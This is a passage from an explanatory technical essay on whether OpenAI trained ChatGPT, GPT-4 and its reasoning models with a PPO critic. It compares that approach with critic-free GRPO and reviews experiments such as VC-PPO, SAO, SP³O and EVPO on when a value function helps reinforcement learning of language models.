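In the post that introduced ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) wrote that it had trained the model with RLHF, using "the same methods as InstructGPT" apart from slight differences in data collection. Human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data, converted into dialogue. Trainers then ranked alternative replies, and OpenAI fitted reward models to the rankings. OpenAI says it used PPO for the last stage and repeated the process several times.

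The argument that ChatGPT had a separate critic has four steps.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| OpenAI trained InstructGPT using PPO and a separate critic | Stated, except that the separation follows from the sizes and starting points |
| OpenAI trained ChatGPT by the same methods, including PPO | Stated |
| Those methods included the critic | Inferred |
| ChatGPT's critic was also a separate network | Inferred |

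The third step is strong because the only differences OpenAI mentions concern data, and replacing the critic would have changed the algorithm. PPO normally has a critic, and OpenAI had used PPO with a critic in all three earlier projects. The acknowledgments for ChatGPT also include nine of the InstructGPT paper's 20 authors, among them Schulman.

The phrase "the same methods" could still refer only to the three broad stages of supervised training, reward modeling and reinforcement learning. In that case, OpenAI might have replaced PPO's critic with another baseline and still called the result PPO. Nothing in the post suggests that OpenAI did this, though the post doesn't rule it out.

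The post doesn't mention a critic, but this is only weak evidence against one, because OpenAI's short descriptions of RLHF tend to leave the critic out. In the three-step outline near the start of the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues describe the last step simply as optimizing a policy against the reward model using PPO. They mention the critic only in their more detailed account of the models. Schulman's outline on TalkRL also leaves out the critic. He goes from human demonstrations to a reward model, then to reinforcement learning against that model, and then to another round with new comparisons. An announcement for the general public is unlikely to give more detail than these outlines.

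The fourth step is a little weaker because it concerns a design choice within PPO. OpenAI moved from a shared network to a separate one in 2020, found that the separate one earned more reward, and kept it for InstructGPT. Starting the critic from the reward model, as both later projects did, also requires a separate network. Nothing in the post suggests that OpenAI went back to sharing, but the post doesn't give the critic's size, which was the clearest evidence of a separate network in InstructGPT's case.

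A separate critic would have influenced ChatGPT only through the updates it helped to compute. Ouyang and colleagues found that PPO made InstructGPT worse at some standard language tasks, so in the last stage of training they combined each PPO update with further training on ordinary text. This further training only taught the policy to predict the next token and did not use the critic.

OpenAI has since added a notice to the ChatGPT post saying that the product has evolved substantially. The inference therefore applies to the model OpenAI released in 2022 and may not apply to later models with the same name.

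### Choosing among answers without a critic

OpenAI's early work also included a way to use a reward model without reinforcement learning. In best-of-N sampling, also known as rejection sampling, a language model generates N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring answer is kept. Schulman described this on TalkRL as searching against the reward model instead of training on it. The method doesn't need a critic because the reward model scores only finished answers.

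Stiennon and colleagues compared best-of-N sampling with PPO. When the two methods reached the same average reward, people judged the summaries to be of similar quality, although the paper doesn't include the figures. The PPO policy had moved further from the supervised model, as measured by KL divergence. For best-of-N sampling, one can calculate the divergence directly:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

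With 64 answers per prompt, this comes to about 3.2.

The comparison shows that good results on this task did not depend on training with a critic. It is weaker evidence about whether PPO needs one, because best-of-N sampling leaves the language model unchanged and shifts computation from training to answering. Best-of-64 sampling generates and scores 64 summaries, while a policy trained with PPO generates one.

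Best-of-N sampling is also a simple form of search, since it generates several answers and selects one. A chat system can run with or without this search, whether or not its model was trained with a critic. OpenAI's description of ChatGPT's training therefore does not establish whether the deployed system selected among several answers.

### GPT-4 and the reasoning models

OpenAI became much less open about its methods with GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits the model's size and details of its data and training method, citing competition and safety. But in the accompanying system card, which deals mainly with risks, OpenAI reported that it fitted a reward model to human rankings and then trained GPT-4 against it with the PPO algorithm.

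The evidence that GPT-4 was trained with a critic is therefore good, but less detailed than the evidence for ChatGPT. It is mostly that PPO normally includes a critic and that OpenAI had used one before. The system card doesn't give the sizes or starting points that would show whether any critic shared GPT-4's network.

OpenAI also gave GPT-4 rewards from what it called rule-based reward models. These were GPT-4 classifiers that checked an answer against written criteria, such as whether it refused a harmful request in the desired way. Their outputs were part of the reward, so they were not critics in the sense used here.

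The next major change was to reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. In the system card for the first of these, o1 (2024), OpenAI attributes the model's reasoning to large-scale reinforcement learning, and the GPT-5 system card (2025) gives a similar description. Reinforcement learning includes both PPO, which uses a critic, and GRPO, which doesn't, so these descriptions are consistent with training with or without a critic.

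OpenAI may have stopped using its 2022 method. Reasoning models can write far more than InstructGPT's limit of 1,000 tokens. At a fixed λ below 1, the longer output makes the training of early tokens depend more heavily on a critic's predictions. For mathematics and programming, an automatic checker can also easily score many answers to the same problem, which makes their average score a more attractive baseline. These are reasons a developer might drop the critic, but they are not evidence that OpenAI did.

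In 2025 OpenAI released the weights of two reasoning models under the name gpt-oss. The gpt-oss model card describes their reinforcement learning as similar to that of o3, another OpenAI reasoning model, but this doesn't show whether a critic was used unless the reader already knows how OpenAI trained o3. The weights don't show this either, because developers normally release only the policy.

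## What other developers have disclosed

DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 without a critic, and after R1's success in 2025 many open developers stopped using critics. At least one released model has since been trained with a critic. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a critic-based method called SAO and reports its use in training GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.AI.

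The table compares these two models with two from earlier sections.

| Model | Date | Algorithm | Critic | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (OpenAI) | 2022 | PPO | Yes | Ouyang and colleagues |
| DeepSeek's mathematics model | 2024 | GRPO | No | *DeepSeekMath* |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | GRPO | No | Wei and colleagues |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.AI) | 2026 | SAO | Yes, for agentic tasks | Hou and colleagues |

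The table covers four models, which is too few to show how common either practice is. It leaves out Claude, Gemini, Llama, Qwen, Kimi and Mistral models, so it can't be used to infer how they were trained.

The evidence is also uneven. The first two rows come from the developers' own papers. The R1 row comes from a description by Wei and colleagues, who work at Scale AI and Carnegie Mellon University, not at DeepSeek. The GLM-5.2 row comes from researchers at Tsinghua University who were close to the training, since two of them did the work as interns at Z.AI. But they say only that Z.AI used SAO in the agentic part of GLM-5.2's reinforcement learning, which trains the model to carry out tasks with tools over many steps. They don't say whether other parts of its training used a critic.

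### Why many open developers dropped the critic

Wei and colleagues write that the open-source community has largely abandoned critics since R1. They say developers give three reasons: GRPO needs less memory, it is simpler to implement, and a critic's estimates are unreliable.

Hou and colleagues estimate that a critic essentially doubles the memory needed for training, which is right if the critic is as large as the policy. The largest InstructGPT model had a much smaller critic, which added only about 3% to the number of parameters in training. The memory argument against using a critic is therefore strongest when the two networks are the same size, as they commonly are.

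Simplicity is harder to measure, but the number of extra decisions is a rough guide. GRPO's baseline is an average, which takes one line of code. A developer who trains a critic has to choose its starting network, its learning rate, how often to update it and what targets it should learn to predict. Manning's textbook chapter lists the critic's starting point and targets among the details that strongly affect training stability. A poor choice may show up only as a policy that fails to improve, and the developer then has to work out which of the two networks is causing the problem.

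The third reason is that the value of a half-finished solution may be hard for a critic to learn. In an interview discussed below, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel recalled an argument for this from DeepSeek's R1 paper, that a model can continue such a solution in many different ways. Patel added that a model writing code often has a wrong idea, then goes back and changes something. Wrong turns are therefore a poor guide to the final score. In the train journey example, the critic's estimate had to account for the policy correcting its slip one time in five. In a solution of 30,000 tokens, the critic would have to estimate the chance that the policy corrects a mistake thousands of tokens later, and that chance changes as the policy improves.

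R1's success probably encouraged developers to use GRPO as much as any of these reasons did. It showed that a developer could train a strong reasoning model without a critic. But without a comparison that trained the same model both ways, developers who copied DeepSeek's method had little evidence about whether a critic would have made R1 worse.

GRPO also suited the automatically checked problems that R1 made popular, because a developer can easily score many answers to each one. It is less attractive when each attempt takes hours or the developer gets only one attempt.

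### Why longer tasks have revived interest in critics

An agent that repairs software may read files, edit code and run tests hundreds of times before anyone can score the result. Each attempt takes a lot of computation, and it is hard to tell from the single score at the end which actions helped.

Wei and colleagues give a mathematical reason why length could make a critic more useful. They consider the simplest policy gradient estimate, which multiplies the final reward by the sum of ∇ log π over all the actions and subtracts no baseline. If the reward lies between 0 and 1, the variance V of this estimate satisfies

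V ≤ C · H

where H is the number of actions and C is a limit on the average squared length of ∇ log π for any one action. The proof is short. The variance of an estimate is at most its average squared length, and a reward of at most 1 cannot make the estimate longer than the sum itself. When the sum is squared, the products of terms from different actions average to zero, for the same reason that a baseline does not change the expected gradient. This leaves H squared terms, each averaging at most C.

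So an answer ten times as long can have up to ten times the variance, and averaging that out could take ten times as many answers. This limit is for an estimate with no baseline, whereas GRPO has one, and the actual noise may grow more slowly. Still, it gives developers a reason to look for better ways to reduce noise as tasks get longer, such as a good critic.

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, has published work of this kind, including a method called VAPO. The rule described earlier, which brings λ closer to 1 as answers get longer, comes from VAPO. Wei and colleagues name VAPO and SAO among the methods that have renewed interest in critics because they reportedly outperformed GRPO. These results do not show which of its products, if any, ByteDance trained with VAPO.

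### How SAO uses its critic

SAO stands for single-rollout asynchronous optimization. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, and "asynchronous" means the policy keeps learning while other attempts are still under way.

In ordinary synchronous training, the policy makes a batch of attempts, and the update begins when all of them are finished. On agentic tasks, some attempts take far longer than others, so many processors sit idle until the slowest is done. Asynchronous training avoids this wait by using each attempt as it finishes. But the policy may have changed several times since an attempt began, so the program learns from actions that the current policy might no longer choose.

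GRPO makes this problem worse because it needs a group of attempts at the same task before it can compute any advantage. If seven attempts take 10 minutes each and the eighth takes two hours, the seven finished attempts have to wait another 110 minutes while the policy continues to change. Hou and colleagues also point out that some settings allow only one attempt, such as when a model learns from a changing environment that cannot be reset.

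SAO therefore makes one attempt at each task and uses it immediately. In one setup, Hou and colleagues train on 128 attempts at 128 different tasks per update, while GRPO uses eight attempts at each of 16 tasks. With only one attempt per task, SAO has no other attempts to compare it with, so it gets its baseline from a critic instead.

The policy's progress therefore depends on the critic's accuracy, which most of SAO's design is meant to improve. In the mathematics experiments, the critic and the policy start from the same fine-tuned language model, whereas OpenAI's early practice was to start the critic from the reward model. Hou and colleagues first train the critic on a large set of examples, because they found that skipping this step held back the early stages of reinforcement learning.

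During reinforcement learning, they update the critic twice for each policy update, which helps it keep up as the policy changes. They also set the critic's learning rate five times as high as the policy's.

Hou and colleagues found that the critic's updates were much larger than the policy's and traced most of the instability to the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text. They froze these layers and trained the network's expert layers, which are divided into blocks so that only a few process any given token. They suggest that freezing helps because the attention layers had already learned during pretraining how to find relevant information, but they did not measure this directly.

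The critic also has to deal with text that the policy did not write. An agent might write a command to run some tests and then receive several thousand tokens of results. Computing a prediction error for each of those tokens would be odd, because the policy did not choose any of them. SAO skips the results and compares the critic's predictions on either side:

δ = r + γ · V(first token of the next action) − V(last token of this action)

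For example, the critic might predict 0.6 at the end of the command and 0.3 at the start of the agent's next message, after the output shows that the tests failed. With γ = 1 and no reward in between, the prediction error is 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3.

The method removes the series of predictions within the results. Hou and colleagues say that this filters out the randomness of the environment's response, which is only partly true because the second prediction still depends on what the tests revealed. The method also stops long results from weakening the connection between actions. An advantage estimate multiplies later errors by λ at each step, and with λ = 0.999, 3,000 tokens of results would reduce the weight of everything after them to about 5%. SAO skips the results, so it applies λ only once.

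SAO relies less on its critic than OpenAI's summarization work did. It sets λ by VAPO's rule, and Wei and colleagues calculate that, with SAO's setting, the final score keeps a weight of about 0.51 at the first token of a long answer. The corresponding weight for OpenAI's longest summaries was about 0.09. SAO trains its critic on the actual rewards, using λ = 1 for the critic's targets, so errors in the critic's predictions for later tokens do not affect those targets.

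SAO also handles outdated attempts with a rule that doesn't involve the critic. It ignores a token if the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the policy generated it falls outside a set range, which is 0.7 to 6 in the mathematics experiments. GRPO can use the same rule, so a fair comparison has to separate the rule's effect from the critic's. SAO did better than GRPO in the tests by Hou and colleagues, but their main experiments trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, so the results do not measure how much the critic contributed to GLM-5.2, which has 750 billion parameters.

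SAO still has the practical drawback that its critic must be trained in advance. *Li²SAO* (2026), a follow-up that also trains a critic, focuses mainly on the errors a critic makes without this preparation. A developer who switches from GRPO to SAO no longer has to run several attempts at each task, but has to use some of the compute this saves to prepare a second network.

### What Sutskever and Schulman said about value functions

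In late 2025, two researchers who had helped build OpenAI spoke publicly about why value functions were out of favor. Both had left the company, so their remarks are better evidence about the field than about how OpenAI trained any particular model.

Ilya Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024 and then founded the company Safe Superintelligence (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025). In that interview, published as Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, he said that value functions "don't play a very prominent role in the things people do".

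He described the usual method as giving a model a problem, letting it take perhaps hundreds of thousands of steps, grading the solution and using that score as the training signal for every step. He then said that this was "ostensibly" how o1 and R1 were trained. This matches R1's use of GRPO. It is also a hint, from someone who worked at OpenAI until the year it released o1, that o1 was trained without a critic.

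It is a weak hint, though. "Ostensibly" suggests that Sutskever was describing how the training appeared from outside, or at least that he did not want to confirm it. His description also fits some training with a critic. He complained that with the usual method, a model learns nothing until it has proposed a solution. InstructGPT's training used a critic and had the same limitation, because the program updated the policy only after answers were complete.

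Sutskever used chess to explain the benefit of a value function. A player who loses a piece can learn immediately that something went wrong, without finishing the game. Similarly, a model might spend a thousand steps on an approach to a mathematics problem before concluding that it is unpromising. A value function could turn that conclusion into a training signal for the decision to try the approach, long before the model reaches an answer. In the terms used here, the critic's prediction drops, and bootstrapping passes the drop back to earlier steps.

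When Patel raised DeepSeek's argument that such predictions might be too hard to learn, Sutskever replied that it showed a "lack of faith in deep learning". He expected developers to use value functions in the future, "if not already", which allows that some systems whose training he did not know about may already have used critics. SAO's use in GLM-5.2, reported the following year, fits his expectation, but a single model is weak evidence.

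Later in the interview, he said value functions would make reinforcement learning more efficient, but that anything possible with them was possible without them, "just more slowly". This agrees with the mathematics of baselines at λ = 1, where a critic affects only the noise. The claim is less certain in practice, because developers have limited time and a slow enough method may never reach the same result.

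Patel and Sutskever also used the term "value function" loosely in the conversation. Patel suggested that a language model acting as a judge could count as one, although a model that judges finished answers does the job of a reward model. Sutskever compared human emotions to a value function because they help people sense whether a decision is going well. Patel asked whether a model might acquire something similar from pretraining alone, and Sutskever thought it could but said this was not obvious. They were discussing value information inside the policy itself, not an explicit critic.

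John Schulman, then at Thinking Machines, a newer AI company, discussed the same subject about three weeks later on a podcast from Cursor, which makes AI programming tools. The *Cursor podcast* listing for 17 December 2025 includes a chapter of about 90 seconds called "The absence of value functions". According to daily.dev's short summary, *John Schulman on dead ends, scaling RL, and building research institutions*, he discussed why value functions were unpopular in reinforcement learning at the time.

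Another summary, TeamDay's *John Schulman*, reports that he thought value functions would return as models take on longer tasks. This would fit the reasoning behind SAO, but the summary names the wrong host for the interview and doesn't quote him on this point, so it is weak evidence of what he said. Neither summary reports him saying anything about a critic in a particular OpenAI model.

The two interviewees, who both have long experience of reinforcement learning, regarded value functions as out of fashion in late 2025. This makes it somewhat more likely that a typical reasoning model of the time had no critic. It is little evidence about the first version of ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained three years earlier, when the company normally used PPO with a critic.

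### What a closed developer's silence shows

When a closed developer says only that it used reinforcement learning, as OpenAI did for o1, its failure to mention a critic is very weak evidence that it didn't use one.

A developer's silence is evidence against a critic only to the extent that a developer who used one would have mentioned it. Suppose a critic is initially as likely as not, developers with a critic leave it out of their public descriptions 95% of the time, and developers without one don't mention the subject 99% of the time. Silence then lowers the probability of a critic from 50% to about 49%. These percentages are invented, but the rate at which developers leave out a critic they used is plausibly high, given that OpenAI's own short outlines of RLHF leave the critic out.

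A company's silence about its training methods does not suggest that they are unusual, because competition, which OpenAI cited in the case of GPT-4, is a reason to withhold ordinary methods as well as new ones. Some ideas about value functions may be commercially sensitive. Sutskever had partly attributed people's efficient learning to the human value function. When Patel asked how developers could train models to learn as efficiently, Sutskever said he had opinions but that circumstances made it hard to discuss them in detail. His answer shows that a researcher may keep quiet about a method he considers promising, but it is not evidence that anyone has made the method work.

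Published work from open developers is a limited guide to what closed developers do. The memory a critic uses may matter less to a company with very large computing resources, and a company that trains agents on long tasks has more reason to want a critic. But a large company can also sample many more attempts, which makes a group average a better baseline.

A disclosure that names the algorithm is much more informative than one that mentions only reinforcement learning, but it may cover only part of the training. Developers often train a model in several stages, and they could use a critic for long agentic tasks, a group average for mathematics problems, and DPO for conversational style in the same model.

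## Experiments that compare training with and without a critic

In experiments on open models, a critic helps most when each update uses few answers, and its advantage lasts longer on long tasks. With enough answers per update, training without a critic usually does about as well. A badly trained critic can also be worse than none. Most of the evidence comes from models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, trained on problems that a program can grade.

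### How a badly trained critic can ruin PPO

Yuan, Yue and colleagues at ByteDance found in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) that PPO can fail completely on long answers with settings that were standard in RLHF. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. They initialized the critic from a reward model and set λ to 0.95, much as in OpenAI's summarization work. The policy's answers soon became much shorter, and its scores fell.

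The program that checked the answers did not score short ones higher, so Yuan and colleagues looked for the cause in the advantages. Reward models are trained to score finished answers, and theirs gave lower scores to less complete text. When used as a critic, it therefore predicted a higher reward as an answer went on, whatever the answer said, and each rise counted as a positive prediction error. Suppose the prediction rises by 0.01 per token. At λ = 0.95, a token far from the end then gets an advantage of about 0.01/(1 − 0.95) = 0.2 even if it contributed nothing. Yuan and colleagues found that this error in the advantages was largest for the earliest tokens. They argue that it made the policy favor early tokens over later ones and so write shorter answers.

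Their first fix was to train the critic before the policy. They froze the policy, sampled answers from it and fitted the critic to the rewards those answers received. After this change, the policy's answers no longer collapsed in length. They also tried training the critic first for 50, 100 or 150 steps. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, the resulting policies scored 20.6%, 30.1% and 25.1% respectively on AIME, a difficult American high-school mathematics competition. They suspect that the critic trained for 150 steps was overfitted.

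The second repair changed the critic's targets. With λ = 0.95, the final reward contributes little to the critic's targets for early tokens, just as it contributes little to the policy's advantages there, so the critic was learning mostly from its own earlier predictions. Yuan and colleagues set λ to 1 for the critic's targets and kept it below 1 for the policy's advantages. They called PPO with both repairs VC-PPO, for "value-calibrated".

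| Method (8,000-token context) | AIME score |
|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6% |
| PPO with a prepared critic | 29.4% |
| GRPO | 35.8% |
| VC-PPO (both repairs) | 41.9% |

With a 16,000-token context, VC-PPO scored 48.8% and GRPO 38.9%. VC-PPO had no advantage on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where it scored 48.8% and GRPO 49.4%. Nearly all the training problems were mathematical.

The second row of the table may describe the same run as another one in the paper, which used λ = 1 for both the policy and the critic. Each is reported at 29.4%, and two of the other three scores are also identical. If they are the same run, the gap between 29.4% and 41.9% shows that the policy benefited from some bootstrapping, but not how much the critic's targets mattered.

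By contrast, Ahmadian and colleagues found that reward fell with each step down from λ = 1. In the VC-PPO experiments, policies scored 41.3% with λ at 0.95 and 41.9% at 0.99, and even λ = 0.9 gave 34.3%. One possible reason for the difference is that the VC-PPO critics had been prepared in advance, so their predictions were more useful. The answers were also much longer, which leaves more noise for bootstrapping to remove.

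A month later, some of the same researchers published *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025). They used the same 32-billion-parameter base model and made seven changes to PPO, some to improve the critic and others to balance exploration. They report that VAPO beat GRPO and DAPO, two methods without a critic, on the 2024 AIME problems. This is good evidence that PPO can be competitive on long answers, but weaker evidence that the critic was responsible, because some of the changes concern exploration.

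### Critics that miss what happens within an answer

A critic can distinguish promising answers from poor ones well but still fail to detect where an answer goes wrong. Li, Yan and colleagues call this "value flattening" in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026). They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with PPO on mathematics problems and examined 64 answers at 19 intermediate points each. From each point, they had the policy complete the answer between 128 and 256 times, and the share of correct completions gave a close estimate of the true value.

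The true value often rose or fell sharply between neighboring points, while the critic's prediction hardly moved and sometimes moved in the wrong direction. During training, the critic got better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, but its predictions varied less within each answer. In the train journey example, the policy's chance of success fell from 0.8 to 0.2 when it made its mistake. A critic with this flaw might predict 0.6 both before and after the mistake.

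Flattening removes much of the reason for having a critic. If the critic predicts the same value throughout an answer, then at λ = 1 every token gets the same advantage, as under RLOO. At λ = 0.95 the result is arguably worse, because the prediction errors are zero until the final reward, and a token 100 places before the last gets only 0.6% of the last token's advantage, however much it affected the reward.

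Li and colleagues identify two causes. The first is in the critic's loss. When the only reward comes at the end and the critic's targets use λ = 1, every token in an answer has the same target, the final reward R. For an answer of T tokens with predictions vₜ and average prediction v̄, the loss splits into two parts:

(1/T) Σ (vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σ (vₜ − v̄)²

The first part depends only on the average prediction. The second is the variance of the predictions within the answer, so reducing the loss on a single answer also makes its predictions more similar to each other. In the earlier three-token example, the predictions were 0.5, 0.7 and 0.4 and the reward was 1. The loss was 0.233, of which 0.218 came from the average being too low and 0.016 from the variance (the parts are rounded).

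This can't be the full explanation, because the loss over many answers is still lowest when the critic predicts the true value at every point. A critic with enough data and training would learn how the value rises and falls, but the penalty matters when training is limited.

The second cause is that neighboring points in an answer share nearly all their text. Li and colleagues found that these points produce similar updates to the critic, so thousands of tokens with the same target act partly like one example repeated many times. Flattening also occurred outside language, in FrozenLake, a game in which an agent crosses a grid of ice with holes in it. When the researchers enlarged the grid without changing the training settings, the critic's predictions became smoother and less accurate.

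Their remedy, SP³O, trains the critic at only three points in most answers, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through, with a fourth at 95% for long ones. The critic still makes a prediction at every token. Its squared error fell by 36%, 11% and 21% at the three main points. The policies improved too:

| Policy | PPO | GRPO | SP³O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 37.6% | 39.3% | 45.6% |
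| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 48.5% | 47.9% | 50.5% |

These scores are averages over seven mathematics benchmarks. SP³O's gain over PPO is 8 points for the smaller model but only 2 for the larger one. Where the critic was trained also mattered a great deal. When it was trained at three randomly chosen points, the smaller model scored 36.6%, slightly below ordinary PPO. Random points also reduce the variance penalty and the repetition, so these two causes, though plausible, don't fully explain why SP³O works.

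### SAO against GRPO

SAO, the critic-based method that Z.AI used in training GLM-5.2, also did better than GRPO in its developers' tests. Hou and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to solve mathematics problems using Python. On the 2025 AIME problems, SAO scored 97.3% and GRPO 84.2%, but GRPO's training had collapsed after about 160 steps. Adding SAO's rule for ignoring outdated tokens made GRPO stable and raised its score to 93.5%, so most of the original gap was not due to the critic.

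The remaining 3.8 points equal about one problem on a 30-problem exam, but SAO also led by about 4 points on each of the three other mathematics benchmarks. On SWE-Bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software, SAO scored 29.8% and the improved GRPO 27.0%. SAO still used eight times as many different problems per update, and that variety may explain some of its advantage.

In another test, which comes closer to isolating the critic, Hou and colleagues kept one attempt per problem but replaced the critic with the average of the last eight rewards for the same problem. The AIME score fell to 79.8%. This shows that a method that makes one attempt per problem needs a good baseline. It is weaker evidence about GRPO, whose baseline comes from several attempts by a recent policy rather than from old rewards.

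How the critic was trained also mattered. Updating the critic once per policy update instead of twice lowered the AIME score from 97.3% to 95.0%, and training all its layers instead of freezing the attention layers lowered it to 90.6%. VAPO also has a critic, but it still collapsed after about 90 steps in this asynchronous setup, where the model learns from outdated attempts.

A critic also helped when the goal changed during training. In a writing task, Hou and colleagues rewarded one style, then switched to another. The policy recovered quickly after each switch when it was trained with a critic, but more slowly when the baseline was an average of the last 128 rewards, because that average still included rewards from before the switch.

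### The same training with only the advantages changed

The most informative comparison so far is by Wei and colleagues at Scale AI. They gave PPO and GRPO the same starting policy, the same number of answers per update and the same policy objective, so the main difference was how each method estimated advantages. The objective ignores outdated tokens, as SAO does, and doesn't use PPO's usual clipping. The experiment therefore compares critics with group averages more than it compares PPO with GRPO as developers normally run them.

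The study includes more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. The others trained small networks to control a simulated pendulum or a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah. Wei and colleagues varied the batch size (the number of complete answers or attempts used in one update), the length of the control tasks, and how heavily PPO relied on bootstrapping. The final score's weight in the advantage of a long answer's first token was about 0.00005 with heavy bootstrapping, 0.14 with light bootstrapping, and 0.51 with very light bootstrapping.

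The mathematics experiments trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 10,000 problems, with answers of up to 4,096 tokens and three runs per setting. The experiments on longer tasks used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, which could issue commands in a computer terminal for up to 64 turns before hidden tests graded the result. These had only one run per setting. The table gives average scores on five mathematics benchmarks and two terminal benchmarks.

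| Task | Batch size | GRPO | PPO, heavy bootstrapping | PPO, light | PPO, very light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3% | 42.4% | 43.0% | 41.5% |
| | 16 | 43.3% | 44.7% | 45.2% | 44.3% |
| | 64 | 44.9% | 45.9% | 45.7% | 45.8% |
| | 256 | 46.5% | 46.0% | 47.3% | 47.2% |
| | 1,024 | 48.3% | 46.3% | 48.1% | 47.9% |
| | 4,096 | 48.1% | 46.9% | 48.2% | 48.1% |
| Terminal | 128 | 29.1% | not tested | 33.8% | 32.0% |
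| | 512 | 32.9% | not tested | 37.5% | 38.8% |
| | 2,048 | 38.9% | not tested | 39.1% | 38.5% |

In mathematics, models trained with a critic scored up to 2.7 points higher than those trained without one at the smallest batch size. GRPO overtook heavily bootstrapped PPO at a batch size of 1,024 and roughly matched the other two versions of PPO at that size and above. The model scored 20.0% before training, so all the methods achieved most of the possible gain even with four answers per update.

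On the terminal tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at the two smaller batch sizes, and the methods tied at 2,048. The margins of error come from testing each trained policy eight times, so they do not measure variation between training runs. PPO's lead is still fairly convincing because it appears at both smaller batch sizes and in both versions. The tie is less certain because chance variation in a single run could hide a real difference of a point or two.

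### Why larger batches favor GRPO

Bootstrapping makes the estimated policy gradient less noisy but can bias it, and larger batches reduce only the noise. Wei and colleagues express this with an approximate formula for how closely an update follows the true gradient:

expected cosine ≈ c / √(1 + ν/B)

The cosine is 1 if the two directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. B is the batch size, and the noise scale ν measures how noisy the estimate is relative to its average. The alignment c is the cosine between the average estimate and the true gradient, so no batch size can achieve a higher cosine than c.

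Suppose a critic reduces ν from 4,000 to 1,000, but its errors reduce c from 1 to 0.8. With 100 answers per update, the expected cosine is 0.24 with the critic and 0.16 without it. With 10,000 answers, it is 0.76 with the critic and 0.85 without it. The two methods are equal at about 4,300 answers per update. Lighter bootstrapping brings c closer to 1, so the critic remains better up to larger batch sizes, or at every batch size. The mathematics results fit this pattern.

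Wei and colleagues could test the formula directly only on the simulated machines, where they estimated the true gradient from about two million attempts. In HalfCheetah, the formula's predictions were typically within 0.003 of the measured cosine. PPO, which uses a critic, had lower alignment than GRPO, which does not, at every checkpoint they compared after the start of training. PPO also had lower noise in 66 of 90 comparisons.

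Longer tasks were noisier. In HalfCheetah, GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 with 5 actions to 4,032 with 200. In Pendulum, GRPO overtook heavily bootstrapped PPO at a batch size of 4 when the task had 5 actions, at 256 with 25, and at 65,536 with 200. In the longest version of HalfCheetah, PPO with less bootstrapping was still ahead at 65,536, the largest batch tested. The terminal tasks fit this pattern because they are longer than the mathematics problems and GRPO needed a larger batch to catch up. But the terminal experiments also used a different model and a different kind of problem, so length may not be the only reason.

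In the experiments with simulated machines, a good critic helped mostly by providing a better baseline. With λ = 1, the critic serves only as a baseline, and PPO's scores were within 0.004 of those with very light bootstrapping, on a scale from 0 to 1.

### What the critics were allowed to see

Scale AI gave its critics reference solutions for the mathematics problems, and the grading tests and intended final state for the terminal tasks. This information makes the policy's success easier to predict, so these results might exaggerate what an ordinary critic can do.

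In mathematics, PPO's lead probably doesn't depend on giving the critic information hidden from the policy. Wei and colleagues repeated the very lightly bootstrapped runs with critics that saw only what the policy saw. At the last token, the informed critic explained 97% of the variation in rewards and the ordinary critic 53%. Yet the trained policies differed by at most 0.9 points on validation problems and 0.3 points on the average of the five benchmarks. The extra information may have made so little difference because the two critics were about equally accurate near the start of an answer, and very light bootstrapping makes the policy less dependent on later predictions. The study has no such comparison for the terminal tasks, so PPO's larger lead there could depend partly on the hidden information.

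Training with a critic saved computation in some comparisons but not others. On the terminal tasks, lightly bootstrapped PPO with a batch of 128 roughly matched GRPO with a batch of 512, using an estimated 91 hours of GPU time instead of 342. The estimate leaves out about 50 hours for preparing the critic, which all the PPO runs shared. Even with all of that time added to a single run, PPO would need less than half as much time as GRPO. At a batch size of 2,048, however, GRPO matched PPO with 18% to 29% less computation.

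### When a critic adds noise

A new critic knows little about the policy, and subtracting its predictions can make the advantages noisier than subtracting a simple average. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, use a quantity called explained variance to detect this:

EV = 1 − Var(G − V) / Var(G)

G is the reward an answer received and V is the critic's prediction. If half of all answers score 1 and the rest score 0, the variance of G is 0.25. If the variance of G − V is 0.20, the critic has an EV of 0.2 and is a better baseline than the average reward. If it is 0.30, the EV is −0.2 and the average reward would be the better baseline.

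Pan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle game, and found that EV stayed low for about the first 150 steps. Learning was faster and steadier when they used the average reward in place of the critic for the first 50 steps, or when they trained the critic for 200 steps before the policy. In FrozenLake, they added random noise to the predictions of a well-trained critic, which changed only the critic's accuracy, and performance fell as the noise increased.

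The EVPO method calculates EV for the answers to each prompt and uses the critic only when EV is positive. The table shows the best success rate each method reached in validation. The mathematics runs used a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Task | PPO | GRPO | EVPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 31.4% | 15.6% | 60.4% |
| FrozenLake | 61.1% | 23.4% | 68.4% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 25.2% | 14.3% | 30.3% |
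| Mathematics | 37.3% | 37.9% | 41.6% |

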